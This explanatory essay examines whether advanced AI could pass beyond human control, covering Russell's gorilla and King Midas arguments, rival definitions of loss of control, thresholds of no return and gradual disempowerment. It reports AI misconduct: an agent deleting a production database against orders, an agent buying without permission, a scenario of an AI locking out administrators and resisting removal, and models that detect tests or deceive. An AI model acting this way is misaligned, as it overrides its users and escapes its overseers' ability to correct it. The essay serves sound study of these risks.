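# Whether advanced AI could pass a point beyond human control, and how the risk might be managed

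## What does Stuart Russell fear that humans could lose?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility in 1951. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of a leading AI textbook, has publicly warned of it since 2014. He asks what would happen to people if machines were much better than humans at achieving objectives, and he uses gorillas as an analogy.

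### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recounts that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that became humans. Gorillas are far stronger than humans, but humans decide how much forest stays standing, and gorillas have no future except the one humans allow them. Hardly anyone wishes gorillas harm, but their fate depends on what a more capable species wants for itself.

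Russell's gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines of "substantially greater intelligence". Supremacy and autonomy are two separate things that humans could lose. Russell poses the problem as a question, although people often retell it as a prophecy.

Russell does not define supremacy or autonomy where he introduces them. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), he takes power to be the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. On that reading, humans are supreme as long as nothing else can stop them from getting their way. Autonomy is closer to running one's own life, and it is possible to have one without the other. Gorillas in a well-kept reserve may spend the day as they please while people decide whether the reserve will exist next year. Humans could also stay formally in charge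 of their machines but lose the skill to manage without them. Russell calls this loss enfeeblement and counts it as a disaster in its own right.

### What Turing left out

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a nation destroys its machines for fear that they will supersede it. On BBC radio the same year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments as a defence, and thought that even if this worked, humanity would feel "greatly humbled".

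These remarks give a reason to expect very able machines, but no reason to expect them to take over. Russell believes that Turing had misaligned objectives in mind. He may be right, but Turing does not say so in the words Russell quotes.

The gap matters to Russell because an unexplained fear of clever machines supports only the policy of not building them, and he doubts that anyone will stop. The ideas appear on whiteboards all over the world, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. The potential benefit is also enormous. He estimates that using general-purpose AI (systems that can quickly learn to do well at any task humans can do) to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. He therefore tries to explain exactly why making AI better would make things worse.

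### The standard model and King Midas

In AI research, the textbook definition of an *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, which includes a thermostat. Engineers in 2026 usually use the word more narrowly for an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that affect other systems.

For most of AI's history, researchers have called an agent intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. This definition comes from a tradition of thought about rational human action that began with Aristotle. Machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, so people specify the objectives and the machine works out which actions will best achieve them. Russell calls this the *standard model*. He sees the same approach in other fields, where control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists design policies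 to maximise welfare.

Let U be the score that the stated objective gives to an outcome, and V the value that people really place on it. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected U. If U and V always rank outcomes in the same order, a better optimiser serves people better. But if V depends on something that U leaves out, the machine will sacrifice that thing whenever doing so raises U even slightly. Russell observes that the best plan by the stated objective will often push whatever people forgot to mention to an extreme value.

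He calls this the *King Midas problem*, after the king in Greek myth who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food, drink and family all turned to gold, and he died as a result. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, applied the lesson to computers in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to beat the man who wrote it. Wiener argued that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

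Engineers can sometimes fix a badly written objective by adding to it. Russell imagines telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles an hour. When the passenger adds the speed limit, the car swerves through traffic to hold its maximum speed, perhaps nudging other cars aside. With enough additions, it drives roughly like a skilled human in a bit of a hurry. This approach works because driving errors are local and engineers can watch the car fail in a simulator or with a professional driver ready to take the wheel. They have nowhere to run such tests for a highly capable system that acts on the whole planet.

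Russell's ocean example shows the problem at that scale. People ask a machine to counter the ocean acidification caused by carbon dioxide. The machine develops a new catalyst that sets off a very rapid reaction between sea and air. The reaction restores the oceans' former chemistry, but it also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. In the notation above, U measures the acidity of the water and contains no term for oxygen. A plan that preserves the oxygen therefore scores no better than one that uses it up, and it scores worse if it takes any longer.

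Given the same instruction, a weaker system that can only summarise research papers would return a reading list. A better one would propose the catalyst, and a chemist checking the reaction would notice that it uses up oxygen. The objective has the same flaw in each case, but a more capable machine can get further in pursuing it before a person steps in. Wiener made a similar point in 1964, when he wrote that "human impotence has shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". Russell therefore thinks that greater ability, which normally fixes a machine that performs badly, makes this fault more dangerous.

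Somebody has to manufacture the catalyst and put it in the sea, but Russell never explains how the machine got the factories or the permission to do this. Sceptics have based a serious argument on this omission.

Russell cites social media as a case that has already happened. Companies set their recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks. An algorithm can do this by finding what a user likes, but it can also do it by changing the user, since people with more extreme views click more predictably. Russell blames the second effect for a good deal of recent politics. The mechanism is plausible and fits his theory, but his stated confidence in it varies. He states it as fact in the book, but qualified it with "I think" in a 2023 interview with CNN.

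The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds the whole picture incoherent. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goal would have to understand that it was causing trouble for the people who set that goal. Russell answers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the machine might well understand that people object, but this would not change its plan unless its objective gave weight to their objections. His answer looks right within the standard model.

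### How much time would there be to notice?

If the danger depends on how far a machine gets before someone intervenes, it matters how fast the machine improves. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, gave a reason to think that people could have little time to intervene. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell notes that people who repeat the argument usually leave out this condition.

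Russell treats the explosion as possible but not certain. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, which would slow the process until it stopped, and he sees no obvious way to rule this out. If the explosion did happen before anyone had learned to control machines only slightly more capable than humans, he thinks there would be no time left to learn. But the gorilla problem does not depend on Good being right, since humans took millions of years to pull ahead of gorillas and the slow pace did not help the gorillas.

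### Objectives that nobody wrote down

In the ocean story, somebody states an objective. Developers of the language models behind today's chatbots and agents instead train a large network to predict the next word in human writing, then adjust it by rewarding some answers and penalising others, without writing a goal into it. In the CNN interview, Russell said that no one, including the developers, knows whether such models have acquired internal goals or what those might be. He added that because people with purposes wrote the training text, the natural result would be a system with similar purposes.

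This changes the diagnosis, because the wish in the Midas story is known but badly chosen, whereas a language model's developers may choose sensible rewards and still not know what the training produced. It also restores some of the force of Brooks's objection, since a system that has absorbed human purposes along with human language is less likely to take an instruction as literally as the gods took Midas's.

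Both cases are examples of *misalignment*, a tendency of an AI system to act against the intentions of those it is meant to serve. Misalignment is distinct from *capability*, which is what a system can do, and from *propensity*, which is how readily it does it. For example, a model may be able to write a very persuasive lie but almost never do so, while a less capable model may lie often and badly. Russell fears a highly capable system with a propensity to pursue the wrong thing, which would lead to what he described to CNN as a chess match between humanity and the machine.

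In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model that it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. In an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell commented, "I think it's about time". According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, he regrets the term "value alignment", which he first used in 2014. People took it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he calls unattainable. He would rather build machines that start out uncertain about what people want and keep learning it.

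### Does the comparison with gorillas hold?

Unlike gorillas, which did not design humans, people design AI and can set its objectives, test it and call it off. Russell grants that people have some say over AI, which they would not have over an invasion by superior aliens. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, concludes that before people go ahead with a design, they should have good arguments that it will spare them the gorillas' fate. This seems right, because being the designers means only that people could avoid that fate. How well it protects them depends on how well they understand what they have made, and Russell thinks they hardly understand language models at all.

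Another complaint is that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is an empty phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does little to help chimpanzees. The reply works, but it complicates Russell's own definition, because he agrees in *If We Succeed* that no single scale fits AI and that there will be no one moment at which it "exceeds human intelligence". The phrase "substantially greater intelligence" in the gorilla problem then has to mean something like greater ability at whatever decides who gets their way.

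With that amendment, the analogy still shows that a species can lose its say over its own future to another that bears it no grudge, even if the first species is better at some things. Anyone who builds machines more capable than people should therefore explain why people would stay in charge. Russell complained in 2019 that the sceptics had not given such an explanation.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since tried to rebut Russell's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the claim that intelligence is not power. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate as their ancestors could not. This power comes from knowledge and tools, they argue, so it is a mistake to rank gorillas, humans and machines by intelligence and infer which will rule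 the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But a capable system must still acquire power before people lose control of it, and they think people can prevent that. The ocean story leaves out this step. They would give each system only the access its task requires, audit it, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. They also point out that people will have AI too, so the fair comparison is between AI and humans who use AI. And they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which would close one route to power. They made this prediction in April 2025, and further progress in AI is more likely to undermine it than any other part of their case.

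Russell expects people to hand power over to machines voluntarily. Machines already interact with billions of users every day, and a system that shapes what those users see can change what they want without threatening anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some of this pressure to give up control. They call letting AI finish larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", and they warn that a rule requiring human approval for every action tends to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to less safe competitors. They expect markets, with help from regulation, to punish firms whose AI is badly controlled, because such systems would make too many mistakes to be worth running. That argument is reasonable for systems whose mistakes are visible, but weaker for the kind Russell describes, which performs well on everything its owner measures.

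## When would a loss of control be unrecoverable?

A firm that loses control of a misbehaving AI system can regain it within minutes if a circuit breaker halts the system. Gorillas, by contrast, now depend on humans for their survival and have no way to change that. Writers use "loss of control" for both situations and many in between, so two people who disagree about how likely it is may have different events in mind.

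### What counts as losing control

The term "loss of control" can be used very broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, acknowledges that the term technically covers a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails. Large groups of experts have mostly adopted a narrower definition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible".

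The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that grew out of a meeting of scientists from 13 countries, uses similar wording, describing advanced AI systems outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Russell sat on the steering committee. The agenda's definition of loss of control includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it, whereas the International Report's chapter on loss of control deals only with the active kind.

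The European Union's Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not mention whether that ability can be regained. Elsewhere, the Code lists difficulty of reversal among six characteristics that can contribute to a risk being "systemic", but not among the three essential ones.

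These wordings differ enough that an event could meet one and fail the other two. "No clear path" describes what people know, so it could be true even if a path exists that nobody has found yet. "Impossible" means that no path exists. "Extremely costly" means that a path exists, but somebody would have to decide whether it was worth taking.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe an incident that counts as a loss of control under one definition but not the other. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. On a literal reading of the EU Code, this was a loss of control because the user could not "reliably direct" the agent. Under the international definition it was not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant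 to include such cases, since a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right, but the Code's definition will not settle many arguments if it needs this much interpretation.

Definitions also differ on how intelligent the AI must be. In their literature review, Stix and colleagues found that some authors tie loss of control to machines more intelligent than humans, and others to superintelligence. Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". On a July 2026 podcast, quoted by Nathan Gardels in the *Noema* article *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he described a system that can achieve its objectives whatever they are, even if they conflict with what people want. This description sets no fixed level of intelligence. A system might be capable enough to achieve its objectives against an unprepared company but far too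 weak to do so against a government that had planned for it, so whether a system is "sufficiently capable" depends partly on human defences.

Some definitions refer to oversight and others to control, and it is possible to have one without the other. An engineer may watch every step a system takes but be unable to stop it, or may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. The international definition also uses the word "anyone", so it does not cover a case in which a single general commands an army of AI systems that nobody else can stop. Everyone else would have lost a great deal, but the systems would still be under someone's control.

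### Apollo Research's three degrees

To address this confusion, Stix and colleagues grade losses of control on two measures. Severity combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more damage and by stopping any harmful process it has already started. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes partway along, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

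Their lowest degree, *deviation*, covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain, such as the deleted database. In another example, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the machines offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The main example is human extinction.

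To find out which degree of loss of control researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome and that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. They then dropped every scenario whose economic cost they could not estimate, which left 12. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption, and the manipulation of people.

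They took the estimated cost of each scenario, half of them from existing research and half from their own rough calculations, and turned it into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, which gives a score of 62. They started from a 2011 risk assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper border is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no agreed figure for that, so its position on the graph is only illustrative. Eight scenarios fell between the borders and the four extinction scenarios fell at the top. None counted as a deviation, since even the least costly,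 at $30 billion, scored 71.

People who write loss-of-control scenarios rarely discuss how hard the harm would be to interrupt, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity. Every scenario therefore lies on the graph's diagonal, and the graph cannot show whether the most severe losses of control are also the hardest to stop. The logarithmic scale also compresses differences at the top, so a catastrophe that cost half as much as extinction would score 98, even though there would be survivors to rebuild after it.

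Their selection of scenarios also favours extinction, because they kept only scenarios whose economic cost could be estimated, and they acknowledge that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, though it is the outcome closest to the gorilla problem. People could be healthy and grow richer every year but be permanently unable to change what AI systems do. The economic cost might be zero or even negative, so a scale based on cost would rank this outcome below a bad software failure, even though a direct measure of persistence would put it at the top.

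### Control as setting and reaching goals

If people can lose control without losing money or lives, control needs its own definition. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that even people who discuss the subject at length seldom give one. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not bound to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or of winning an honest lottery, because no amount of effort makes winning reliable.

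They think that a person, a company or humanity as a whole must meet four conditions to be in control:

1. It can set goals, and change them when they fail or stop making sense. A person in a coma cannot do this.
2. It has a working control loop, which means that it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over. A thermostat with a dead sensor would fail here.
3. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings throw at it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this *requisite variety* in 1956. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may lack it in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year lacks it in any weather.
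4. The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with its own. A delivery company whose driver steals the parcels has a working truck and a sensible route, but it has still lost control of the delivery.

People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive safely. If the truck ends up in a ditch, the driver has lost control but the company hasn't, because it can send another truck. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. The crew then lost control of the ship, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers might still have reached New York, as some did. At each stage people could still achieve a wider goal, until most of those on board could no longer be saved.

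Chin and colleagues think humanity's loss of control could be irreversible if it ruled out the futures people would most want and wore down their ability to set goals as well as reach them. They also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may stop working properly even though no AI is running it.

This account's weakness is its breadth. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system, found that quality fell and committed to rehiring staff. Chin and colleagues count this as a loss of control and accept that, by their definition, such losses have been possible for a very long time. A government could not base an emergency plan on a definition that includes cases like Klarna's. But the account does require anyone who predicts a loss of control to specify who would lose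 it and which goals they could no longer reach, and a definition of the point of no return needs both.

### Where the threshold lies

The *unrecoverable threshold* is the point after which no feasible human action would restore human control. "Human control" here means that some people, somewhere, can reliably direct, modify or shut down the AI systems that matter. This requires them to be able to notice a problem and decide what they want, as well as operate the controls.

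An action that people could begin at a given time is feasible if it meets three conditions: they are willing to make the sacrifices it requires, it would take effect in the time they have, and it is likely enough to restore control to be worth relying on. The threshold is the earliest moment after which no action will ever meet all three conditions again. Losing access to a system for a week therefore doesn't cross the threshold if engineers can get back to it the week after.

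The threshold for an unrecoverable loss of control is better thought of as a zone than as a line, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that in the first year after losing control of an AI system, people can regain it by cancelling the system's accounts, which costs $1 million, takes an hour and has a 99% chance of success. By the third year they would have to close data centres in several countries, which costs $50 billion, takes a week and has a 70% chance of success. By the fifth year they could only switch off most of the world's computers for a month, which costs $20 trillion and has a 20% chance of success. After that they have no options. A government that insists on at least an even chance of success would place the threshold between the third year and the fifth. One that would pay any price for a 10% chance would place it after the fifth. The two governments agree on all the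 facts and differ only in how much they would risk and spend.

The international definition covers this whole zone because it includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as cases where it is "impossible". That breadth suits a report meant to warn governments about severe risks, but it is less useful for deciding what to do in the third year, when the only thing that matters is which of the two applies.

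It is also unclear whether an action is feasible if people could take it but will not. Switching off a profitable system may be technically easy but politically hopeless. If a lack of political will is enough to make an action infeasible, the threshold could come very early. But an election or a frightening accident might then restore the will to act, in which case the loss of control was not unrecoverable. It seems better to count an action as infeasible only when nothing would plausibly persuade people to take it in time. A softer point of no return, where people depend on AI systems too heavily to want control back, raises separate problems.

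### Why the threshold can come before the takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people choosing careers in AI safety should plan around the date when their work would stop making a difference, rather than the day when AI systems visibly take power. He calls the first date the point of no return and thinks it might come years before the second.

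He offers three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers will release their own versions before anyone can persuade them to stop. In the second, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

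The first example is the most convincing. The developer fully controls the machine in its own laboratory but can do nothing with it to stop the others. The definition of the threshold needs a small extension to cover such cases, because "restore" suggests that people have already lost control. They can also cross the threshold while they still have control, if no feasible action would prevent the loss or reverse it afterwards.

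The other two examples are weaker because they rest on predictions about politics. Voters have turned against profitable industries before, and people who have stopped listening to one another sometimes start again. Kokotajlo also defines his point of no return by the influence of "AI risk reducers", a fairly small group. They could lose their influence while a government or the public still had plenty. So his date may come before the threshold for humanity, and somebody outside the group could still put things right after it.

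These objections don't refute Kokotajlo's main argument. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares the problem to climate change, where the effects are so delayed that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before it happens. Kokotajlo adds that influence over the future might decline over several years instead of disappearing in a day, and that this decline may already have begun.

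### Russell's two transitions

In the *Noema* article, Russell makes a related distinction between two transitions. The later one is the loss of control itself, "where we no longer have a say in what happens". The earlier one comes when there is no longer enough time to solve the control problem (how to keep such systems under human control) before AI reaches that level. Russell thinks the earlier transition is much harder to perceive.

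The last chance to prevent a loss of control could pass years before any AI is capable of taking control. Suppose, as an invented example, that such AI will arrive in 2035 and that solving the control problem takes twelve years. The work then has to start by 2023. Nothing dramatic happens that year, when AI systems are still harmless and 2035 seems far away. But a team that starts in 2026 finishes in 2038, three years too late.

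While the work proceeds at the planned speed, the time needed to finish it and the time until the capability arrives both shrink by a year every year, so the margin between them stays the same. If nobody is doing the work, only the time until the capability arrives gets shorter. Russell says that people at AI companies tell him they do not know how to solve the problem and are "not really even working on it", because they are busy with the next version of their product. If they are right, the margin shrinks by a year every year. But this broad claim rests on private conversations, and the companies do publish research on controlling their models.

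Missing the 2023 deadline would not make the loss of control unrecoverable. People who start in 2026 could still delay the capability by three years, find a way to do the work in nine years, or combine a shorter delay with faster work. Passing the earlier transition becomes unrecoverable only when none of these options is feasible. Russell sees competition as the main obstacle to delay. He says a chief executive who paused alone would lose the business and then the job, although the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they would stop if everyone else did. A pause is therefore difficult to arrange, but not impossible.

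In a passage quoted in Gardels's article, Russell talks about what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens", which puts the later transition in the future. He reports that most of the people he talks to think the earlier one has passed. They may well be right, but nobody knows how representative they are. The article itself gives a somewhat different impression. According to its headline, AI has already entered the transition, and Gardels writes that, in Russell's view, AI has crossed the threshold that scientists had long feared.

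It is hard to be sure of the latest safe date to start work on keeping AI under human control. Suppose that AI capable of escaping control could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2045, and that finding a way to control it could take from eight to twenty years. The latest safe starting date would then be somewhere between 2010 and 2037. AI adds to the uncertainty because it can speed up this research, but it can also speed up the development of more capable AI.

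### Could anyone recognise the threshold before crossing it?

Probably nobody could say exactly when a loss of control became unrecoverable. The International Report says it is still difficult to determine how capable a model would have to be before the risk of it undermining human control justified mandatory safeguards. Even if experts agreed on a level, it would be hard to tell when a model had reached it, because capabilities might combine in ways that nobody yet understands. The Singapore Consensus describes assessing this risk as much more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. It adds that some models can now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

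Loss of control may also have no clear beginning. Stix and colleagues call it a "creeping problem", because the damage may appear long after the events that made it inevitable. They distinguish loss of control from a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have enough access and ability to cause it and only a trigger is missing. Such a state could last for years while everything appeared normal.

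People could know that a loss of control was unrecoverable only if they knew that every possible action would fail, including actions nobody has tried or thought of. Regaining control would prove that the loss had been recoverable, but a failed attempt would prove only that one method did not work. People may therefore keep trying for years after recovery has become impossible, or give up while it is still possible.

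They can watch the quantities that determine where the threshold lies. For example, they can rehearse switching off an important system, measure how long it takes and what it costs, and see whether the hospital or the bank can manage without it. If each yearly rehearsal takes longer and costs more than the last, the threshold is getting closer, even if nobody can say how close. Small failures such as the deleted database are useful in the same way, and Stix and colleagues think some of them may serve as early warnings.

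Rehearsals have limits because the system may have no reason to resist, or may recognise that it is in an exercise. Nor can anyone yet calculate the point at which a loss of control over AI would become unrecoverable, as a shipbuilder can work out from drawings how many flooded compartments will sink a ship. People also increasingly depend on AI to produce the results of rehearsals, since leading developers now use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this puts AI inside the sensing part of the control loop. If those systems became unreliable, people could lose control and the means of noticing it at the same time, so the measurements are most useful if people take them while they can still check them by hand.

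## Could humans lose their autonomy without any AI system resisting them?

Humans could lose their say over the future even if every AI system followed instructions and every off switch worked. People would hand over work and decisions because AI handled them better or more cheaply, until they no longer had the skill or influence to take them back.

Russell worries that relying on machines could lead to enfeeblement, the loss of skill. In *Human Compatible* he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, which each generation has had to do to keep society running. If machines keep it running instead, the practical reason to learn disappears, and Russell thinks learning might decay very rapidly unless people take steps to preserve it. He recommends E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people spend their days giving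 and hearing lectures while a machine looks after them, and nobody can mend the machine when it breaks down.

Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But a company that sold such a machine would have to compete with one whose machine always helped. Whether people keep their skills therefore depends on the incentives of firms and governments as well as on the machine's design.

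### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

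In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because firms need their work. If AI did the work instead, wages would disappear and firms would have less reason to care what people wanted to buy. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. If so, rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

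States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call *rentier states*, can more easily ignore their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Even a dictator needs police officers, and automating the police might remove the possibility that they refuse an order.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems that write and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users spread its conversations online, the text ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later easily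 be led to adopt the same persona.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems cannot be relied on to keep each other in check, because a remedy in one can weaken another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, it would solve the economic problem but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Humans could lose their autonomy in this way even if every AI system behaved well. Firms that insist on human approval lose business, as Narayanan and Kapoor also warn, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments.

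The argument's weak point is its reliance on the state's need for its people. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were strong before it found oil. It is an imperfect test, because it still taxes its citizens' work, but it suggests that rights established while a state needs its people might outlast some of that need.

### Three ways to be disempowered

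Losing influence is different from going hungry, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, offers terms for the difference. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, was writing about AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions the possibility that widespread AI could make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, then sets it aside. His categories are still useful here:

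- *Domination* means that someone has illegitimate power over you. A basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation* means that you can no longer build a good life for yourself, with food, shelter and friends.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

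Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but make an ever smaller share of the decisions, from a severe one, in which they cannot afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. In Bales's terms, the mild outcome is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, roughly the condition of gorillas in a well-kept reserve, and the severe outcome adds incapacitation. It is harder to say whether the gradual route involves domination, because people may have agreed to every step, as the basketball players agreed to join their team, but unlike the players they may be unable to back out.

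Any of these conditions could be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of routes to catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence alone does not qualify.

### An off switch that nobody wants to use

Gabriel Alfour, in *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, distinguishes two points of no return. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from switching them off. At the soft point, people could switch the systems off but will not, because the economy, the armed forces or their love lives depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and is about as irrecoverable as the hard one.

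A reader objected in the comments that political will can come back. Alfour replied that he meant a stage at which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern is left. That stage would cross the unrecoverable threshold, but claiming we could reach it is much stronger than claiming that people like their AI systems too much to give them up, and an outside observer would struggle to tell the two situations apart. His comparison with the hard point also seems overstated, because people could escape ordinary dependence by changing their minds, but that would not be enough against a system that could stop them from acting.

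Another comment on the post mentioned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its people-pleasing style. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected, and chief executive Sam Altman soon promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal (Willison, 2025). In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work. So far the case fits Alfour's description well, because OpenAI could switch the model off and decided against it.

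After a six-month reprieve, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) had reported it would. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Those who did protested again, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. The campaign was still running in October, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described it in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter now wanted OpenAI to publish the trained model so that others could run it, which would leave the company unable to switch it off.

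Users' attachment delayed the shutdown but did not prevent it. This is some evidence against a soft point of no return for a single chatbot. However, OpenAI could offer a newer model as a replacement, and most users had already moved to it. A far harder test would be switching off ChatGPT altogether, or the systems that run a bank, without a replacement.

### What AI use does to individual skills

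Direct evidence of enfeeblement comes from studies of individuals. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They do not say whether this means 6% of the earlier rate or six percentage points. If the starting rate were a hypothetical 30%, it would fall to 28.2% in the first case and 24% in the second. Either drop could matter to patients. But other changes during those months may have contributed to the drop, and the result does not show whether the skill returns with practice.

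In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It differs from enfeeblement because someone who lets an error through to save effort may be able to correct it. The finding about effort is more useful to designers, who can make corrections easier but cannot choose their users' attitudes.

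A third study, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. The researchers linked this to people handing mental work over to the tools, but another possible explanation is that people who dislike such work use AI more.

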